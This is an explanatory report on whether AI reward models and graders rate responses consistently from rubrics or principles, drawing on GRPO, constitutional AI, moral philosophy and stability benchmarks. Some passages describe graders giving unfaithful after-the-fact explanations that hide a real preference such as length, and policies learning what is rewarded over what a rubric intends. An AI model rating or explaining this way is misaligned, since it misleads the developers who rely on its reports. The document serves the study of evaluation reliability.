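# Whether AI reward models and graders can be held to consistent ratings from stated grounds

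## Reward models, AI graders and the grounds they are given

A grader is an AI model that rates the responses of another AI model. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use graders to test and train their models. A grader may return a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no on a single requirement, or a choice between two responses. It often has written grounds, which are the reasons the rating should rest on, and it sometimes writes reasons of its own. The question is whether its ratings follow consistently from those grounds. A model trained on the ratings learns to produce the kind of response that gets high ones, which may differ from what the written grounds describe.

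Some tasks need no AI grader because a program can check the answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, a program compared answers to maths problems with the known solutions and ran code against test cases (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Programs can't check this way whether medical advice is sound or a letter of condolence is tactful. People can judge these things, but not fast enough for training. The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in that work, used 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, or more than five million in total.

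### Two answers about painkillers

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) together. The developer has a rubric for this question, which lists criteria that a response either meets or fails and gives each one a weight. The criteria are also invented and are not medical guidance.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
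|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user that most adults may take both | 5 | met | met |
| Gives the daily limit of each drug | 3 | failed | met |
| Names the people who should ask a doctor first | 2 | met | failed |

If the rating is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, A gets 7 and B gets 8, so B is slightly better by this rubric.

### How a rating changes the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A grader rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. A grader whose ratings train the policy is called a reward model.

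One such algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the grader rates each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average rating from each response's rating and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. It then makes responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. It also caps the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

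This arithmetic makes small inconsistencies matter. If four responses get 8, 8, 6 and 6, the average is 7, the standard deviation is 1, and the training signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Ratings of 7.1, 7.1, 6.9 and 6.9 would produce the same signals. So if a grader's ratings of near-equal responses shift by a few tenths of a point, the policy can move in the opposite direction. If all the responses get the same rating, the signal is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the ratings for that prompt have no effect.

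The policy learns only from the numerical rating. If response A gets a higher rating than response B because its tone is warmer, the algorithm makes warm responses more likely, whatever the rubric contains. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the training methods it compares rely fully on the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning had errors in about 20% of its labels.

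### Graders that return only a number

Early reward models learned from human choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement nobody had a ready formula for.

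Five years later OpenAI used the same idea to make a language model follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train a policy.

Both projects rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. The reward model assigns each response a number r, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

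P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A rating difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The training algorithm uses pairs for which the human choice is known, and adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the formula's probability for that choice. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every rating leaves the differences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their ratings so that responses written by the contractors themselves averaged zero.

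A scalar reward model is a grader that outputs only a number, so it cannot state grounds for its ratings. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number. If that number is 1.2 for response A and 0.2 for response B, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A.

The training data have the same gap. A contractor's ranking records that B beat A, but not whether the daily limits, the length or the tone decided it. The contractors had detailed written instructions, but the reward model took in only prompts and responses, so the instructions could influence it only through the contractors' choices. Reward models still predicted the preferences of contractors whose data they had not trained on about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with one another (about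 73%). That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show what the ratings are based on.

### Graders that write an explanation first

A language model used for rating can give reasons if it keeps its ability to write. A prompted grader is a general-purpose language model that is given a response and instructed to judge it, which many papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". A generative reward model is a language model trained further to rate responses. Either can write an explanation before its verdict. Because language models produce text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it, the explanation can influence the verdict, though it may not.

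In *Constitutional AI*, an early example from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses, and asked which response fitted the principle better. In one version, they read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, with no explanation from the model. In another, the model reasoned step by step before it answered.

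On 438 test comparisons, reasoning first made the larger models much better at picking the right response. But the models usually named a winner in their explanation, so the probabilities they then gave were near 0% or 100% and no longer showed how close the comparison had been. The team got better training results after forcing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

Even when a grader writes an explanation, the policy may never learn from that grader directly. Bai and colleagues used the model's choices to train a second model, which returned only a score, and the policy learned from that score. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that one of DeepSeek's language models compared pairs of responses, and that 66,000 of those comparisons were used to train a scalar reward model for helpfulness. Another scalar model, for safety, was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each response labeled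 "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. In these cases the grounds shaped the labels, but the scalar models learned only from the labels.

The alternative is to show the grader the stated grounds whenever it rates a response during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate 16 responses to each prompt using a rubric, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to update the model being trained from those ratings. A developer could describe either arrangement as training a model "on written rules", but only the second lets anyone compare a rating used in training with the text the grader had when it gave that rating.

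### Where the grounds come from

The 16 principles that Bai and colleagues wrote for their grader are a general ruleset, meaning rules of conduct that can be used to judge any response to any prompt. They were motivated partly by legibility, since anyone can read 16 sentences but nobody can read and summarize the tens of thousands of labels needed to train on human preferences. Cost was another attraction. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes feedback from AI models as a major trend, much cheaper than human feedback and, in initial studies, about as good or better on benchmarks.

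A ruleset covers every prompt, but the grader has to work out what the rules mean for each one. Under one of the 16 principles, the grader should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the painkiller case, a grader could choose A under that principle, since a wise person would mention who should see a doctor, or B, since a wise person would mention the daily limits. Both readings are reasonable, so something in the grader has to settle the choice.

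*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared principles written against particular problematic traits with a constitution that asked only for what is "best for humanity". The general version discouraged the traits nearly as well as the specific one, which suggests that a ruleset can contain very little and still produce good behaviour. But the result is awkward for consistency with stated grounds. Almost any rating is compatible with a phrase like "best for humanity", so the grader's standards must have come largely from what it had already learned.

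Another approach is to write a separate rubric for each prompt. Such rubrics were already used to test models when, in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used them as a source of rewards in medicine and science. One of their medical prompts describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to using the correct formula, another 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and smaller weights to lesser points. This rubric leaves much less room for interpretation than an appeal to wisdom and friendliness.

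A language model wrote most of these rubrics, working from a reference answer to each prompt. Training with them produced HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain 1-to-10 ratings. HealthBench is a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in training and also graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that one grader. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

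In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a ruleset as a probability distribution over possible criteria before the prompt is known, P(R), and a rubric as what that distribution narrows to once the prompt x is known, P(R | x). They offer this as a way to organise the field and don't claim that every system carries out the calculation. It captures how a rule such as "be accurate and avoid harm" might become "give the daily limit of each drug" when the question is about painkillers. A person or model has to make that step, and a grader given only a ruleset makes it afresh each time.

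The remaining source of grounds is the grader itself. For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used 1-to-10 ratings from a grader that had the prompt and the response but no criteria, so any standard it applied was its own. Other systems have the model propose a rubric before the rating. A rubric like the one for the painkiller question is written before the responses, and an outsider can check each rating against it. But a grader that writes its reasons after seeing the response can choose a standard that suits the response it favours.

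A rubric doesn't rule this out either. Suppose a grader receives the painkiller rubric and both responses, and prefers A "because it is more complete". Completeness is not one of the criteria. If it means the number of criteria met, A and B tie at two each, and if it includes the weights, B is ahead. The grader may have overlooked the missing daily limits, given the advice about doctors more weight than the rubric allows, or favoured A for its length or tone and come up with a more acceptable reason afterwards. The explanation fits all of these, and the policy is trained on the same rating in each case.

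## What it means for a rating to be consistent with its grounds

"Consistent" can mean several things when people use it of a grader. The painkiller example is enough to tell five of them apart.

### Five requirements

Stability means that the same input gets the same rating, even if someone runs the grader again, swaps the order of two responses or changes the prompt's layout. A grader that gives the same response a 7 on one call and a 9 on the next is unstable.

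Support means that the rating follows from the stated grounds, taken as true. In the painkiller rubric, a response that meets the first and third criteria and fails the second gets 5 + 2 = 7. If a grader returns those verdicts with a rating of 9, the rating has no support. But ratings can have support without stability. Suppose response A tells the user to "stick to the dose on the packet". On one call the grader counts this as giving the daily limits and returns 10, and on the next call it doesn't and returns 7. Both ratings have support, because each follows from the verdicts the grader gave on that call.

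An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the rating. Suppose a grader always prefers the longer response, and B is longer than A. The grader correctly writes that B gives the daily limits and A doesn't, then gives B an 8 and A a 7, as the rubric's arithmetic requires. These ratings are stable and supported, but the explanation is unfaithful because it omits length, the actual reason B scored higher. This requirement doesn't apply to a scalar reward model, which gives no explanation.

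A rating responds correctly to change if it moves when a ground changes and stays the same when only something else does. If an editor deletes the daily limits from B, its rating should fall from 8 to 5. If the editor only turns the paragraphs into bullet points, it should stay at 8. The grader that goes by length would miss the deletion if an equally long sentence about taking tablets with food replaced the limits. Researchers build contrast pairs to catch this. A faithful explanation wouldn't fix the problem, because a grader could accurately report that it chose B for its length and still be rating by something outside the rubric.

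The remaining requirement is that people would accept the grounds. A grader could meet the other four standards while applying a rubric that gives 8 of its 10 points to a cheerful tone, but few patients would want a chatbot trained on those ratings. It also isn't always obvious whose acceptance counts. A pharmacist might think that naming the people who should see a doctor deserves far more than 2 points, and a user with a headache might disagree.

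### Consistent and wrong

A grader that gives every response 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 is perfectly stable but useless, because GRPO can't learn from identical ratings. It fails the other requirements because the rubric supports 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, and removing the daily limits from B doesn't change its rating.

A grader can still be wrong even if it is stable, gives supported ratings, explains them faithfully and responds correctly to every change. If the person who wrote the rubric was mistaken about the drugs and gave 5 points for telling users never to combine them, a perfectly consistent grader would train the chatbot to give that false advice.

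If one response gets both a 7 and a 9 on the same grounds, at least one of those ratings is wrong, and we can tell without knowing the correct rating. This makes consistency much easier to test than accuracy, which requires a set of correct ratings to compare against.

### Treating like cases alike

The demand that two responses with the same grounds get the same rating rests on a short argument:

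1. The grader gives response x the rating r on grounds G.
2. If G is enough for r in the case of x, it is enough wherever G is present.
3. So any response y with G must get r.

Meeting the first criterion isn't enough for a 7, so for response A, G has to be the whole profile (first and third criteria met, second failed). It follows that any answer to the painkiller question with that profile gets a 7, however it is phrased.

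The argument comes from the English moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who called this feature of judgements universalizability. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, traced decisions to a principle of conduct and a statement of the facts. Someone who keeps quiet because a remark would be false is acting on a principle such as "never say what is false", and also has to know that the remark is false. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Dislodging Butterflies from the Supervenient*, sets out a more formal version that Hare published in 1984. Write N for some set of natural (roughly, descriptive) properties and V for a value such as "good". Anyone who judges that a is V must then subscribe to the premises of an inference like this one:

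For all x, if x is N, then x is V. 
a is N. 
So a is V.

Hare was writing about value judgements, but the inference applies to any judgement made for reasons, including ratings. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, insisted that universalizability is a logical thesis from which nothing substantially moral follows. Likewise, if response A gets 7 and another response with the same profile gets 5, we can infer that the two ratings are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

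Supervenience is a weaker idea behind universalizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* explains it as the claim that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. *Non-factualism and evaluative supervenience* (2024) gives the example that if St. Francis is a good man, then a man exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must be good too. For graders, this means that two responses can't get different ratings unless something else about them differs. Supervenience would therefore allow different ratings for two responses that differ only by a comma, whereas premise 2 allows different ratings only where the grounds differ.

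Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks Hare's account leaves something out. Most people believe a painting is beautiful because of its colours and forms, and consistency can't establish that "because". He imagines an "addicted butterfly" that lands on a red rose by chance and from then on lands only on red roses. Its behaviour is consistent, but the rose's redness doesn't explain the first landing. A grader could likewise give the first answer with A's profile a 7 for no reason, then give 7 to every later answer with that profile. It would treat like cases alike, but its standard wouldn't have come from the rubric.

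His remedy is a stronger form of supervenience, which he takes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim:

Nec ∀x (Vx → ∃N (Nx and Nec ∀y (Ny → Vy)))

Put in words, the formula is that, necessarily, anything that has the value V has some natural properties N such that, necessarily, anything with N has V. The new part is the second "necessarily", which extends the claim to cases that never come up. For a grader, this means that a record of past ratings isn't sufficient evidence. Someone also has to ask what rating B would have got without the daily limits, which is the same requirement as the right response to change. Even then, Rønnow-Rasmussen adds in a footnote, the formula doesn't capture which property holds because of the other. For example, everything coloured takes up space, but not because it is coloured.

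### Whether a ground counts the same way everywhere

Premise 2 is true only if a ground has the same force in every case where it appears. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of something in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, brevity counts in favour of a summary but against a proof that skips steps the reader needs.

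The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark to show how context can change the force of a reason. A remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all. Dancy calls the offensiveness a defeater, because it cancels the reason instead of outweighing it. A receptive audience is an enabler, since the humour wouldn't count without one, and a mood that badly needs lightening is an intensifier.

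The painkiller case can have defeaters too. The rubric awards 3 points for giving the daily limits. If the user has mentioned liver disease, the standard limit for paracetamol may be too high for her, and the sentence that would otherwise earn 3 points becomes a reason to lower the rating.

Dancy aimed this objection at Hare, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dancy's reading of Hare is open to dispute. Hare's N can be a whole set of properties, so the schema doesn't commit him to the claim that brevity alone always counts the same way. A possible reply to Dancy is therefore that if two responses get different ratings, someone must be able to state a relevant difference between them. If one short text is a summary and the other is a proof, the ground is "short, and a summary" rather than just "short", and premise 2 still holds.

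In *Ethics without reasons?*, Roger Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples are of non-ultimate reasons. Brevity looks like one of these, since it matters only as a way of helping the reader, and a complete proof also helps the reader. The objection is persuasive as philosophy but awkward for anyone writing a rubric, because "gives the reader what they need" holds for both summaries and proofs but is much harder to apply consistently than "is under 200 words".

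The rejoinder is that no two responses are alike in every respect, so a grader that has given 7 and 5 to answers with the same profile can always cite a semicolon or a different opening sentence. If any difference can justify a different rating, the argument doesn't rule out any ratings. Adding more context to each ground makes this problem worse. As the philosopher A. W. Price has pointed out, large bundles of facts seldom recur, and premise 2 never applies if no second response has the same G.

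So the difference has to be relevant. Both camps accept that a complete description of a case isn't a moral principle, because it includes irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A generalist (someone who thinks morality is best understood through principles) can also test whether the semicolon is relevant by checking a handful of other responses that contain one. If the semicolon explains a loss of two points here, it should lower the score by two points there too. Dancy wouldn't accept this test, because he thinks a feature may matter in one case and nowhere else.

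That defence suits a wise person better than a grader. Particularists, who share Dancy's opposition to principles, often compare good moral judgement to trained perception or a skill, and we may well trust an experienced doctor who says that this patient is different. But a grader first has to show that it has the skill, because a grader with no standard at all would also find a fresh reason for every discrepancy. Demanding a statable difference doesn't refute Dancy, but it seems a sensible working rule for graders, provided that someone states the difference in advance or others can check it on further responses.

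### What follows for a fixed rubric

A generalist can treat every failure of a fixed rubric as a drafting error. Several generalists have argued that holism is compatible with rules, since reasons, enablers and defeaters may follow a pattern that people can write down. A longer version of the painkiller rubric could award the 3 points for stating the standard limits unless the user mentions liver disease, and in that case award them for advice to ask a doctor about the right dose.

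A particularist expects the exceptions never to run out, so that a rubric is at best a useful summary of earlier cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest form of particularism denies that there are any defensible moral principles. A more cautious form allows that there may be some, but treats them as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Particularism also challenges the practice of adding up the weights of the criteria met. That sum is a simple case of what the philosopher Selim Berker calls a combinatorial function, a formula that takes all the reasons in a case and returns the verdict. Berker argues that particularists have to deny that any finite formula can do this, and that they then can't explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. That may be a serious problem for particularism,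 but it doesn't show that 5, 3 and 2 are the right weights for a rubric.

Richard Holton takes an intermediate position. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle takes over. A rubric could similarly give the profile a 7 unless something outside the list matters, in which case the grader would report the extra factor rather than quietly adjust the score.

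Writing a rubric for a single prompt removes much of the disagreement, because every response answers the same question. It can't remove all of it, because a response can bring in new context. For example, a response that asks about liver problems before giving any limits would fail the second criterion, but some doctors might think it the best answer.

None of this justifies a grader changing its verdict when someone swaps the order of the responses. The question and both texts are the same, and no particularist would count the order as morally relevant. Stability is therefore the least controversial of the five requirements, as well as the weakest.

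### Tests of stability

The simplest test of consistency is repetition, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines as asking a grader to compare the same two responses to the same question many times, with everything else about the call fixed, and looking at the spread of the verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), cited in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), found that graders give materially different scores on repeated runs of a single prompt.

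Other tests check whether a grader's judgments are logically consistent. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) treats the grader as a function that compares two items and tests it for three properties. Commutativity means that the order of the items makes no difference. Transitivity means that a grader that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Negation invariance means that a grader that picks A as the better response picks B when asked which is worse. One can also have the grader score each response separately and check whether the scores agree with its choices between pairs.

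Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the tests of order, transitivity and agreement between scores and choices on thirteen models. Their test suite, SAGE, requires no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the grader compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, so a full run produces 19,500 verdicts.

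The questions come with two sets of answers. The easy set has answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. The hard set is the better guide to training, where a reward model rates a group of responses from the same policy.

In each comparison the grader returns y = 1 if the response shown first is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 for a tie. Swapping the order should reverse the sign. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which it doesn't:

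IPI = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / 15

A grader that always chose the first response would get an IPI of 1, and one that tossed a coin would average 0.5. The other measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Feng and colleagues average both measures over all the questions. The table shows some of their results, with IPI as a percentage.

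| Grader | Pairs flipped, easy set | Pairs flipped, hard set | Changes needed per question, hard set | Scores agree with choices, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 | 40.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 | not tested |

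Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the thirteen models, but it contradicted itself on a quarter of the hard pairs. The abstract also reports nearly a quarter for GPT-5, but the detailed results give 44% for GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their grader in training, performed at about chance level. They used it to score responses against a rubric rather than choose between pairs, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is still a concern. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

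These flips may occur because the grader favours a position or because its answers vary between calls. SAGE can't separate the two causes because it tests each order only once. When Feng and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times with two of the models, the averages barely changed. This shows that the measure is reliable, but not that individual verdicts are, since a grader that chose by coin toss would also flip about half of its pairs in every run.

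### Cycles, close calls and ties

Few of the contradictions in SAGE need cycles of preference (A over B, B over C, C over A) to explain them, though a cycle seems more serious than a flip because no ranking can contain it. Each flipped pair requires changing at least one verdict, since its two verdicts can't both fit a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped a quarter of 15 pairs, or 3.75 per question, which accounts for most of the 4.1 changes it needed.

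*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Across its graders, the rate of non-transitive triads (sets of three responses whose pairwise judgments don't fit a ranking) correlated strongly with the rate of order flips (0.928). Both problems seem to come largely from the same difficulty in choosing between close pairs.

Some violations of transitivity may not be mistakes. Suppose three responses deserve 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and the grader can't detect a difference smaller than half a point. It ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefers the third to the first. SAGE counts this as a contradiction, because in a strict ranking two responses that tie with a third must also tie with each other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that this pattern can be valid, and finds that most non-transitive triads involve it.

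If flips occur mostly on close pairs, they may matter little in a test that compares whole models over thousands of questions, since the two responses in a close pair are nearly equal. They are much harder to dismiss in training, where GRPO can turn small differences between ratings into full-sized training signals.

The grader's own confidence doesn't identify the close calls either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Depending on the model, between about 24% and just over 45% of preferences flipped when the order of the passages was reversed. In around three quarters of those cases, the model gave opposite answers with confidence above 0.95 both times. Judging relevance to a search is a narrower task than judging the quality of medical advice, but there is no obvious reason to expect better calibration on the harder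 task.

The problem also occurs with long responses, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that its extent varied substantially between models and datasets. A common remedy is to ask the grader about each pair in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie. This makes the combined verdict independent of the order, but it doesn't give the grader a better standard. Even a grader that called every pair a tie would score a perfect 0 on both SAGE measures, as would the grader that rates everything 0.85.

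Among real graders, which aren't built to exploit that loophole, stability and accuracy do go together. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between the SAGE measures and the error rate was about 0.8 on LLMBar and nearly 0.9 on RewardBench 2, two benchmarks that have reference answers. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign when no answer key is available, though stability alone doesn't show that a grader is right.

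### Scores that contradict choices

Feng and colleagues also had each model score each answer on its own twice, and averaged the two scores. They then checked whether the model also preferred the answer with the higher average when it compared the two answers directly. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices 78% of the time on the easy set and 42% on the hard set, the best result on both.

Ties probably explain much of why agreement is below 50%, which looks worse than chance. If two good answers both score 8, the scores can't match a definite preference for one of them. Graders do bunch their scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which most of the absolute ratings that models gave to academic papers were 6 or 7.

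A grader can do well on one test of stability and badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the thirteen models for avoiding order flips on the hard set, but eighth for agreement between its scores and choices. GPT-5-Chat ranked eighth for avoiding flips and first for agreement. Llama 3.1 8B flipped more hard pairs than any other model but ranked third for agreement. A developer who plans to train on scores therefore learns little from a test of pairwise choices.

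### People, and a fixed standard for each question

Twenty graduate-level annotators judged 50 of the SAGE questions, and their verdicts conflicted on 33% of the hard pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators to prevent people from remembering their earlier answers. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

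Training a model specifically to grade usually made it more stable. M-Prometheus-7B flipped 53% of the hard pairs, against 82% for the general model it was built on. The training could also make a model less stable. JudgeLRM-3B flipped 76%, against 69% for its base model. Writing an explanation before the verdict made many models more stable on the easy set. On the hard set, it helped some weaker models a great deal, but DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better without one.

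In the most relevant experiment on written grounds, Feng and colleagues tested whether graders are inconsistent because they apply different criteria to the same question depending on which two answers they see, which the paper calls situational preference. They had the model write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Order flips fell by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. Shifting criteria do seem to be part of the problem, but most of the instability remained even with the criteria fixed. A grader can use the same rubric each time and still judge differently whether a response meets a criterion, or how much that criterion should count.

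## Computing a rating from separate criteria

A developer can stop a grader from deciding how much each criterion counts by leaving that step to a formula. The grader only decides whether the response meets each criterion, and ordinary code works out the rating R:

R = sum(w_k × m_k) / sum(w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and m_k is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it fails. For the two painkiller answers this gives:

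R(A) = (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.7

R(B) = (5 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8

Given those six verdicts, B has to rank above A. A grader that would have preferred A "because it is more complete" can't change the ranking, since the formula has no term for that preference. Every rating computed this way follows from the verdicts by arithmetic, so the verdicts support it.

The formula doesn't ensure that the verdicts are correct. If the grader accepts "stick to the dose on the packet" as giving the daily limits, A's rating rises to 1.0 and A wins. Wrongly denying B credit for either the daily limits or the basic answer would also put A ahead. The formula doesn't check the list of criteria or their weights either, so it would work just as exactly with a rubric that gives 5 points for telling users never to combine the drugs. But it makes mistakes easier to find. A pharmacist who thinks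 1.0 is too high for A can check three verdicts instead of disputing a single number.

### Weights fitted to examples

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes an early use of such sums in training. The aim was to train a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing safe ones. Human annotators had fallen back on their own preferences where the instructions were unclear. In one experiment, some favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

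The team split its policy into true-or-false propositions about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it uses judgmental language". A language model answered yes or no to each one. The formula used the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than a 1 or 0, so a doubtful case counted for less than a clear one. Some terms in the sum combined several propositions into a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable".

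To set the weights, the team had a model write groups of responses whose correct order followed from the policy. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a group might contain a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a response with the forbidden content. The team then fitted the weights so that the totals ranked the responses in that order. A developer who uses this method has to decide which responses are better, but doesn't have to choose how many points an apology is worth.

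The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The model trained on human feedback was about as safe as the resulting model, but it refused more safe requests.

A rating computed from separate criteria depends on accurate verdicts. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and compared graders of four sizes with those labels. The smallest grader was right about 44% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and the largest was right 93.6% of the time. When a rating depends on many verdicts, even the largest grader's errors add up. If they were independent, it would get twenty verdicts in a row right only about 27% of the time.

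The rules also supplied only part of the reward, because Mu and colleagues added the sum from the rules to a helpfulness score from a scalar reward model. In principle, a response could make up for breaking a rule with a high helpfulness score, which nobody can check against the policy.

### One score for the whole rubric

A grader can instead see the whole rubric and give one score. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ways, which they called explicit and implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately, and the weighted sum was the reward. In implicit aggregation, the same grader read all the criteria, each labelled by importance, and was instructed to consider them "holistically" and return a whole number from 1 to 10.

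Training with the single score produced the better policy overall, and the gain of up to 31% on HealthBench came from that policy. Both policies beat the model they started from. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed sums are easier to interpret and control but "can be brittle", and they leave the choice to the developer.

They don't establish why the single score did better. One plausible reason is that a grader asked for a single score can mark a response down for a dangerous sentence that no criterion mentions. That would help with rubrics written by a language model, which probably have gaps. But the same freedom lets the grader give A an 8 and B a 7 even when the rubric supports the opposite order.

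Badly chosen weights don't look like the main problem. In a separate comparison, policies trained on rubrics with importance labels scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, while those trained on the same rubrics without labels scored 38.8%, a gap small enough to be noise. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

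The rubric helped the grader even when it returned only one score. The team took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and had a model write a worse version of each. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest graders improved most.

### Overall verdicts and the scores beneath them

Some graders return both an overall verdict and a score on each criterion, so researchers can measure how far the verdict follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The grader compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. All six judgements used a five-step scale from much better to much worse.

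The researchers then fitted a regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the overall verdict o from the five scores f:

o = β0 + β1 f1 + β2 f2 + β3 f3 + β4 f4 + β5 f5 + error

R² is the share of the variation in o that the weighted scores explain. A second regression added squares and products of the scores, in case the grader combined them in a more complicated way, but it rarely explained more than a few extra percent. The table shows the share left unexplained.

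| Grader | Variation in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures are striking because the test uses whichever weights best fit the grader, rather than weights chosen in advance. Even the best weights predicted almost nothing for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

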